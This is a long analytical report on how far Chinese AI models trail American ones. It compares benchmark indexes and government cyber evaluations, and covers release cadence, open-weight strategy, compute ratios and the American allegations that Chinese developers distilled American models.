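The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. The suspicion is reasonable, because CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to secure American leadership in AI, and outsiders can't rerun the private tests on which DeepSeek's model did badly. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, published its formula, and reproduced one of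 DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

Epoch's index is an independent check because Epoch doesn't use CAISI's private tests. By September 2026 it gave V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under GPT-5's 150, which supports CAISI's finding of a lag of about eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher, with 151.0 points, a level an American model had first reached about six months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so K2.6 may not have been better. Still, eight months is a fair estimate of DeepSeek's lag, though it may slightly overstate China's.

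CAISI's next evaluation doesn't suggest that the gap is widening either. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as one released five months earlier. In long exercises on simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far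 as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

The institute considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also don't show whether a model that got stuck lacked cyber skill or the ability to plan over a long task. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. More importantly, it warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

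### A worked example: Kimi K3 in July 2026

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old at the time, so by Moonshot's own figures the gap appeared to be under two months, or none.

The Artificial Analysis index, a weighted average of many tests run by the benchmarking company of that name, gave a similar result. K3 ranked just above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days (1.61 months) old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days (1.22 months) old. scaling01 interpolated between the two models' scores to estimate a lag of 1.48 months. Fitting a line through each country's best models gave a larger gap of 2.89 months.

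On Epoch's index, the gap was more than three times as long. scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for K3 from the results available in the first days. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5), which gives a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The fitted lines gave a gap of 6.1 months.

Epoch later put K3 at 157.3, and the same interpolation on Epoch's September scores gives a gap of 4.9 months. Epoch's 90% range for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which on the American trend line means a gap of anywhere from a little over seven months down to about three. A one-month change between two such estimates is therefore weak evidence that the gap has changed.

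To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when a Chinese company would match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had published the model's score only on its own version of the index, so scaling01 converted it to Epoch's scale and got about 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would reach 161 on December 23, 2026, which is 8.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Z.ai's trend gave a gap of 8.8 months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5, and the trend for the best Chinese models from any company gave 11 months.

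The size of the gap depends on the starting date. When K3 appeared on July 16, Moonshot was about five months from the forecast date, because more than three months had passed since April. Counting from February 24, when Anthropic's in-house use began, gives ten months. The longer figures are the relevant ones for a company that has just finished a new model and wants to know how long it could delay release. They also assume that Chinese progress would continue at the same speed if the leaders slowed down, although that speed might change.

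The gap was larger still in offensive cyber skill, an area governments care about. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. On ExploitBench, a public test, leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated network exercise with 32 steps, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, K3 step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes these results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so they measured what American companies have, not what an ordinary customer can use.

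K3 was about level with the frontier at building web pages, several months behind overall, and far behind at cyber tasks. Any single figure for its lag averages over these differences.

### Where the measurements go wrong

Other Chinese models have had results similar to K3's. The table compares the gap in months for three Chinese models on the day each came out. The first two Artificial Analysis figures come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the third comes from scaling01. The Epoch figures come from matching the scores Epoch published in September 2026 to the dates when American models first reached them.

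| Model | Developer's own tests | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 | 2.2 | about 9 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | up to 2 | 3.4 | about 7 | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | under 2 | 1.5 | about 5 | cyber scores only |

Developers' own tests and the Artificial Analysis index show short gaps, while Epoch and CAISI show long ones. The pattern holds for all three models, so it is unlikely to be chance. The choice of tests explains part of it. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks for K3 included 12 on vision and 12 on agentic work (carrying out tasks in many steps), but none on cyber, biology or chemistry and, in scaling01's view, no serious mathematics. On Epoch's own difficult mathematics test, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Artificial Analysis index has a milder form of this problem, since agentic work and short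 coding problems make up 58% of its weight.

The Artificial Analysis index is still a good guide to everyday usefulness, according to scaling01, and may be all a company needs to choose a coding assistant. But Epoch's or CAISI's figures are better for judging when China will have a model that can break into networks or do original research.

The choice of index affects forecasts even more than it affects the current gap. scaling01's July 2026 extrapolation of both countries' trends has Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on Epoch's.

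Training for public tests has a similar effect. A developer that knows which benchmarks journalists quote can train its model on similar tasks, and the score then rises faster than the general ability it is meant to measure. This needn't involve cheating, and American companies have the same incentive.

Two Chinese models have trailed American ones by much more on a private test than on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Opus 4.8's 90.9%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps secret, it scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench against 78% for GPT-5.5, but the two models were within about three points of each other on each of CAISI's three public mathematics tests. PortBench alone can't prove that Chinese developers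 train towards benchmarks, because their models might just be worse at that kind of programming. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, which makes it more plausible that they do.

Unreleased American models cause an error in the other direction, because every estimate above leaves out models that a company uses only in-house. In July 2026, scaling01 thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished stronger models and were holding them back because they were unsure what the government would allow. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 believes that American companies test theirs for longer before release, which could make the true lead about a month longer than the estimates.

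If American companies delayed their releases by three months and changed nothing else, the measured lead would shrink by up to three months while the real one stayed the same. Critics could then cite the charts as evidence that the delay had given away the lead. If the companies delayed training instead, a smaller measured lead could reflect a real loss. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the published indexes.

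The last common mistake is to quote the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the US. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch's estimate of four months, UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months and yaroslavvb's figures all compare open models with closed ones.

Some leading Chinese models are closed. Alibaba offers Qwen 4 only through its own service, and its Qwen3-Max was also closed. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* listed Z.ai's model as proprietary at its release in August 2026. Counting only open models leaves these out and can make China look weaker than it is. Some open-weight models are American, such as those from Thinking Machines. If one of them became the best in the world, the gap between open and closed models would narrow, but China would be no closer to the frontier.

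### The figures for November and December 2026

The gap appears to have widened since the summer. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models between the two.

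Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn, so GLM-5.3's August score of 60 on the same index can't be compared with the later 47, and the lower score doesn't show that Chinese models declined. Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, so part of the 18-point difference comes from the new method. Nobody has yet converted that difference into a lag in months.

Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is the best recent estimate of the overall lag, though it compares only two models and predates Fable 5.2. The same article says the lag could grow to nine months if tighter limits on chips and distillation slow Chinese developers further. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a four-month lag in September, but that estimate compared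 open-weight models with the frontier.

Epoch's older scores put a rough upper limit on the gap. American companies reached K3's level around mid-February 2026. Even if no Chinese model had improved on K3 since July, the backward-looking gap in early December would be about nine and a half months, and any progress in GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro shortens it. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable range for the gap in overall ability at the end of 2026. Someone who needs a single number could use seven months, which is also Epoch's long-run average.

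More precise measurement might not change many minds. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, but people have kept describing China as catching up.

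The future gap is even less certain, because the forecast dates for matching Mythos Preview fall in late December 2026 and the models that were most likely to do it are delayed. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later and Moonshot's Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027. Unless K3.1 Pro or another interim model has already reached that level, a Chinese developer will have needed between nine months and well over a year to match the model Anthropic announced in April.

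## Tracking the pace of Chinese open-weight releases

Anyone planning a delay also needs to know how often strong Chinese models come out, because each one adds to the pressure on the company that is delaying. The table covers four Chinese developers from the release of DeepSeek V3 onwards. It includes R1 and each new version of a developer's main model, but leaves out small updates, experimental versions and models meant for a single machine. A dash marks a missing figure or a developer's first entry.

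| Date | Developer | Model | Parameters | Weights | Days since developer's previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 26, 2024 | DeepSeek | V3 | 671bn | Open | – |
| Jan 20, 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 671bn | Open | 25 |
| Apr 28, 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 235bn | Open | – |
| Jul 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 1tn | Open | – |
| Aug 21, 2025 | DeepSeek | V3.1 | 671bn | Open | 213 |
| Sep 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | – | Closed | about 140 |
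| Dec 1, 2025 | DeepSeek | V3.2 | 671bn | Open | 102 |
| Jan 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | – | Open | about 180 |
| Early Apr 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus | – | Closed | about 200 |
| Apr 20, 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 1.1tn | Open | about 90 |
| Apr 24, 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 1.6tn | Open | 144 |
| Mid-Jun 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | – | Open | – |
| Jul 16, 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 2.8tn | Open from Jul 27 | 87 |
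| Jul 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max (preview) | 2.4tn | Opening planned | about 110 |
| Aug 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | – | Closed at release | about 60 |
| Sep 10, 2026 | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 552bn | Open | 139 |
| Oct 23, 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8tn | Open from Nov 4 | 99 |
| Nov 16, 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 2.4tn | Closed | about 120 |
| Nov 23, 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 750bn | – | about 100 |

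DeepSeek (2025) gives exact dates for its own releases. For the other developers, some press reports give only a month, so an interval marked "about" could be off by two weeks or more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives the months for K2 and K2.5 and the date of GLM-5.4. The Qwen dates come from The Decoder's *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors* (2025), Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026), NDTV, and TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). According to Clark's *Import AI 465*, GLM-5.2 came out 4.3 months after Claude Opus 4.6, which places it in mid-June.

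### Whether the intervals are shortening

None of the four developers has clearly sped up. DeepSeek's last three intervals between releases were 102, 144 and 139 days, and Moonshot's were about 90, 87 and 99. In 2026, a new version has usually come three to five months after the previous one.

The models have grown much larger, though. Alibaba's flagship grew tenfold between Qwen3 and Qwen4-Max, and Moonshot's nearly tripled between K2 and K3, so these companies kept releasing models at roughly the same pace while taking on bigger training runs. Size is only a loose guide to ability. V4.1-Flash has about a third of V4 Pro's parameters, yet DeepSeek (2026) reports that it does better on benchmarks, and the company is retiring the larger model.

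The apparent pace of releases depends more on what counts as a major release than on any trend. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations counted only K2, K2.5 and K3, which came six months apart. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 generations came 484 days apart, and V3.2, released between them, was no larger than V3. DeepSeek did not release a new generation within a year of R1, but it did release a somewhat better model roughly every four or five months.

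Together, the four companies released 11 of these models between early April and November 23, 2026, or one every three and a half weeks. One or two Chinese releases would normally occur during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. Critics could easily blame the delay for those releases, although the Chinese companies would have started work on the models long before the delay began.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

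Open weights let a company reach users without owning enough servers to serve them all. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for K3 within days of launch because it was short of chips (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Once the weights were out, other companies could run K3 on their own hardware, though they need a lot of it. Moonshot recommends connecting at least 64 server chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*.

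Publishing weights also gets around distrust of Chinese services. A Western bank that would never send customer records to a server in China can download the model and run it on its own servers, though it still has to trust the model itself.

Releasing open weights also builds a young company's reputation. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from about $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, and passed $1 billion in August, the month after K3's release. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) adds that investors recently valued the company at about $50 billion. K3 might have earned much of that revenue as a closed model, but the free download gave developers everywhere a reason to try it.

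The role of state policy is harder to weigh. A March 2026 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described open models as a way to reinforce China's industrial dominance, because developers who adopt them come to depend on Chinese cloud services. That account describes a benefit to the state more than a state directive. Alibaba and ByteDance both keep their best models closed, so Beijing evidently does not insist on openness.

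### What openness costs

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model without paying its developer, so the developer cannot charge much more than the cost of running the model. Moonshot has begun to resist this through its licences. The licence for K2 Thinking, a version from November 2025, asked very large users only to display the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the K3.1 Pro licence requires a company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

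Cheap open models also hurt other Chinese developers. Shares in MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba fell sharply in Hong Kong when DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash at a steep discount in September, according to *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model* (The Straits Times).

Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it can recover some of the revenue it loses by giving models away. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who try a free Qwen model on their own machines later need Alibaba's cloud for the finished product. Moonshot has no such business and rents the computing power it uses from others.

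### The best models are becoming less open

Alibaba decided that its most capable models were worth more closed, even though it has a cloud business. In September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, its first major model without open weights. In the spring of 2026 it launched three closed models within three days and promised that open models would continue in "developer-friendly sizes". Jordamøn connects the change to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. In July Alibaba said it planned to open Qwen3.8-Max, but that model's successor, Qwen4-Max, is available only through Alibaba's service, with smaller open versions to follow.

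DeepSeek has moved more cautiously and for a different stated reason. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle, even for the strongest models, and that he saw no advantage for ByteDance in keeping its model closed. Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* (2026) contrasts those remarks with a policy DeepSeek published on December 3 that allows it to withhold weights it considers too dangerous.

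The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will test a model without the safeguards of its own service, since those do not travel with the weights, and then place it in one of three tiers for each risk. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the details:

- L1: the model is weaker than the best open-weight model in that area, and DeepSeek may publish it after the usual safety tests.
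- L2: it matches or beats the best open-weight model but trails the closed frontier. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3: it matches or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if tests show an adequate margin of safety below its limits.

A model's tier depends on what competitors have released, so if Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that needed committee approval last month may fall into L1 without having become any safer. The committee is also internal, with members from management and the product team as well as from safety, so the policy will mean little until it stops a release the company wanted to make. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes conditions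 on future releases, not a general retreat.

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit its cyber skills. It reports that the model solved 81% of the problems on a cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The reduction is small, and Moonshot cannot undo the release if somebody trains the missing skill back in.

### Downloads, use and price

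Chinese open-weight models are now very popular. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Introduces Qwen3, Setting New Benchmark in Open-Source AI with Hybrid Reasoning* (2025) claimed 300 million downloads for the Qwen family. By January 2026, Qwen had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and had overtaken Meta's Llama. The number of models developers had built from Qwen rose much less over the same nine months, from just over 100,000 to 113,000, assuming Alibaba and Jordamøn counted them the same way.

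OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, publishes usage figures measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In the 30 days to October 7, 2026, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens, more than any other model, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). By the second week of November, V4.1-Flash was handling 59 trillion a week. A week later, seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese and accounted for 89% of the top ten's tokens, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

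OpenRouter's figures don't measure China's share of the whole market because they exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers compare models and switch readily. Meituan's LongCat reached the top three within weeks of its release in June, and according to Gul, the phone maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens within a year of releasing its first model.

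The most quoted figure for Western firms' use of Chinese models is an estimate from a partner at Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of US start-ups build on them. It is one investor's impression, and it is far more plausible as a share of start-ups that build on open models than as a share of all start-ups.

Price explains much of the demand. A million output tokens from V4.1-Flash cost $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak times, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. For the same amount, Alibaba charges $4.50 for Qwen4-Max and Moonshot charges $10 for K3.1 Pro. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* lists prices of $20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Claude Opus 5. Even at peak times, DeepSeek charges about a twentieth of what Anthropic does. The gap in price per finished task can be smaller or larger, because some models use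 many more tokens than others to reach the same answer.

None of this shows that the models are at the frontier. Every download counts equally, whether a laboratory is installing a giant model or an automated test is fetching a tiny one again. Few organisations can run a model the size of K3, so the most downloaded models tend to be small. Alibaba's open Qwen 3.8-27B, which many people can run themselves, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for the best American model. DeepSeek's most popular model is the smallest in its new family. Customers choose it because it is good enough and very cheap. That matters a great deal for who supplies the world's AI, but it hardly matters for estimating how long China would need to match Claude Mythos Preview.

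### How Washington and investors read R1

The two releases that caused the most alarm, R1 and K3, each produced a quick verdict that later evidence only partly supported.

Investors took R1 as proof that a small company could match OpenAI with far fewer resources. That made American companies' enormous spending on chips and data centres look wasteful to them, and US technology shares lost about $1 trillion. Trump called R1's release a wake-up call for American industry.

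The part about price has held up well. American developers still charge many times more than DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's low prices attracted so many users that it soon ran short of chips. It suffered a five-hour outage in October 2026, and on November 16 it began limiting free use to reserve chips for paying customers. After years without outside investors, it raised about 150 billion yuan (some $22 billion) in 2026, and reportedly plans to spend the largest share on its own gigawatt-scale data centre.

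R1 did not put Chinese labs in the lead either. When DeepSeek released V4 15 months later, it said its models were about three to six months behind the best, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. Analysts expected V4 to move markets less than R1 had, as The AI Track's *DeepSeek V4 Launches With 1M Context and Lower-Cost Claims* notes, presumably because investors were used to cheap, capable Chinese models by then.

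### How they read Kimi K3

K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, a first for a Chinese model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that it showed the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, thought investors might have to rethink their assumptions if businesses moved from expensive American models to free Chinese ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, called K3 genuinely capable.

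K3 was as good at web programming as its first users said, but British and American government testers soon found it far behind in cyber skills. Clark, who is not neutral because he co-founded Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to build K3 and of using Nvidia servers in Thailand in spite of export controls. The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, combining capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Distillation and the architectural changes could both have helped. If even half of the American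 account is right, K3 is a poor measure of what Chinese developers could do without American chips and models.

K3's release is not enough to support Sacks's conclusion about regulation. It showed that a Chinese company could come close on some tasks, but not how much any particular American rule would slow American companies. A shortage of chips held Moonshot back in the following months.

### Signs of slowing in late 2026

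That shortage may now lengthen the intervals between releases. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters in November that the company expects to take 12 months or more between major releases, instead of its usual six, if it loses all its overseas computing power. The same person, who also gave the mid-2027 estimate for Kimi K4, said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and started looking for computing power in Europe.

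Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and the release may slip into 2027, which one source attributes to new American restrictions. Some of the delay began before the restrictions, because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which reuses an existing model of 750 billion parameters.

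These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's longest estimate assumes it loses all overseas access, which has not happened. American officials will decide on licences case by case, and some data-centre operators may keep serving Chinese customers until February 17, 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But the reports of delays have some support, because GLM-5.5 has already missed its planned date.

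Chinese developers are unlikely to slow down by the same amount. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been preparing to use Huawei's. DeepSeek already serves V4.1-Flash to many users on Huawei's newest chip. However, Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that each Huawei chip earns only about 37% as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's. Serving a finished model is also easier than training a new one.

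A slowdown would show first in the largest new models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on computing power to hamper the long pretraining runs behind flagships such as K4, and limits on distillation to hamper the updates in between. So far the updates have continued. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3, and GLM-5.4 about 100 days after GLM-5.3. Chinese labs could therefore keep announcing a new model every few weeks through the first half of 2027 while their most ambitious models fall further behind schedule.

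## Finding what keeps Chinese developers close

The shortages of late 2026 hurt Chinese developers because they depend heavily on American chips and models. They have far less compute than their US rivals, which alone should put them more than a year behind, yet the gap is about seven months. Analysts attribute much of the difference to drafting, a term from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. In AI, drafting covers all the ways that following a rival makes progress easier, such as training on the rival's answers or copying a method someone else has already tested.

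### How much less compute they have

Analysts put the American advantage in compute at between five and 16 times, mostly because they count different things. The largest figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, which compared the top labs in each country, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic took its figure from a study of what would happen if Washington tightened its restrictions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares company budgets, while its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* has an older estimate for the two countries as a whole.

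| US advantage | Estimate | Date | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | IFP | cited in autumn 2026 | Compute available to the top labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad |
| 11 times | Study cited by Anthropic | May 2026 | American compute and that of China's AI sector, if controls tighten |
| Over 10 times | Epoch AI | April 2026 | Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined |
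| 9 times | Parrack | 2026 | AI compute of each country |
| About 7 times | Epoch AI | October 2026 | Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 (72% and about 10%) |
| 5 times | AI Futures Project | based on 2025 spending | AI compute of each country |

The 11 is a conditional forecast, so the 16 isn't an upward revision of it. Comparing top labs probably gives a higher ratio than comparing countries, because China divides its chips among more developers. Counting chips by location misses those that Chinese companies use abroad, such as the ones ByteDance rents in Malaysia.

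Smuggling makes every estimate less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. China had acquired roughly 1.2 million by other means, so its total could be from 1.5 to 2.8 million. The ratio of US to Chinese compute could vary by a factor of nearly two across that range.

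Another common figure is that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI, in an analysis updated in September, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips also have much weaker specifications, so the totals come to 880,000 and 23 million H100 equivalents. At the favourable end of the uncertainty range, Huawei reaches 6%. The 4% figure compares the two companies' annual production, while the ratios in the table mostly describe the compute developers can use. Chinese developers can use far more than Huawei makes because so many of their chips are American.

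### How distillation saves compute

Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from. They rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. American companies now use more than half their compute for this and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that trains on the finished solutions can skip most of the failed attempts and reuse each solution many times. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, said the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

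DeepSeek's experiments with R1 suggest how much a weaker model can learn from a stronger one. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of maths problems, against 97% for R1, but only 62% on graduate-level science questions, against 72%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in maths but only 34% in science, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. From this and similar evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

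Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so the lead can be measured in doublings of compute. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to 3.25 months. The 6.5 months therefore equal two doublings, or four times the compute, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

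The estimate of distillation's effect depends heavily on the starting ratio. By the same arithmetic, a sevenfold advantage corresponds to a gap of about nine months, and a fivefold advantage to about seven and a half. The measured gap is about seven months, so the fivefold ratio leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. Besides subtraction, IFP used experiments like DeepSeek's, though ChinaTalk describes that evidence as scarce. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly found that the gap could almost double without distillation. Half a year is a reasonable central estimate of distillation's effect, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

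### What is known about Chinese distillation, and what is alleged

Chinese researchers have published accounts of training models on answers from American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers confirm the practice, but they describe small, open projects and don't show how anyone built a flagship model.

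The American accusations concern secret collection on a far larger scale. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June the company told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million more in about six weeks. By September Anthropic was accusing five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million of them, collected over three months, to Alibaba. The fivefold rise in Alibaba's figure is partly due to the longer period, and Anthropic may also have become better at recognising the accounts.

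CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a follower can choose its questions to build a particular skill. Anthropic says the Chinese companies mainly wanted coding skills. MiniMax made about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges reported in February and concentrated on agentic coding. That is also one of the fields where Chinese models come closest to American ones.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy,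 and CyberInsider reports that they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

These allegations are serious and supported by considerable evidence, but they remain unproven. Anthropic can see its own traffic, but outsiders can't inspect the account records, and it is hard to tell who is behind a proxy service. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the web is full of chatbot text that any developer might collect by accident.

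How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is even less certain. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Message counts can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure how much a model improved.

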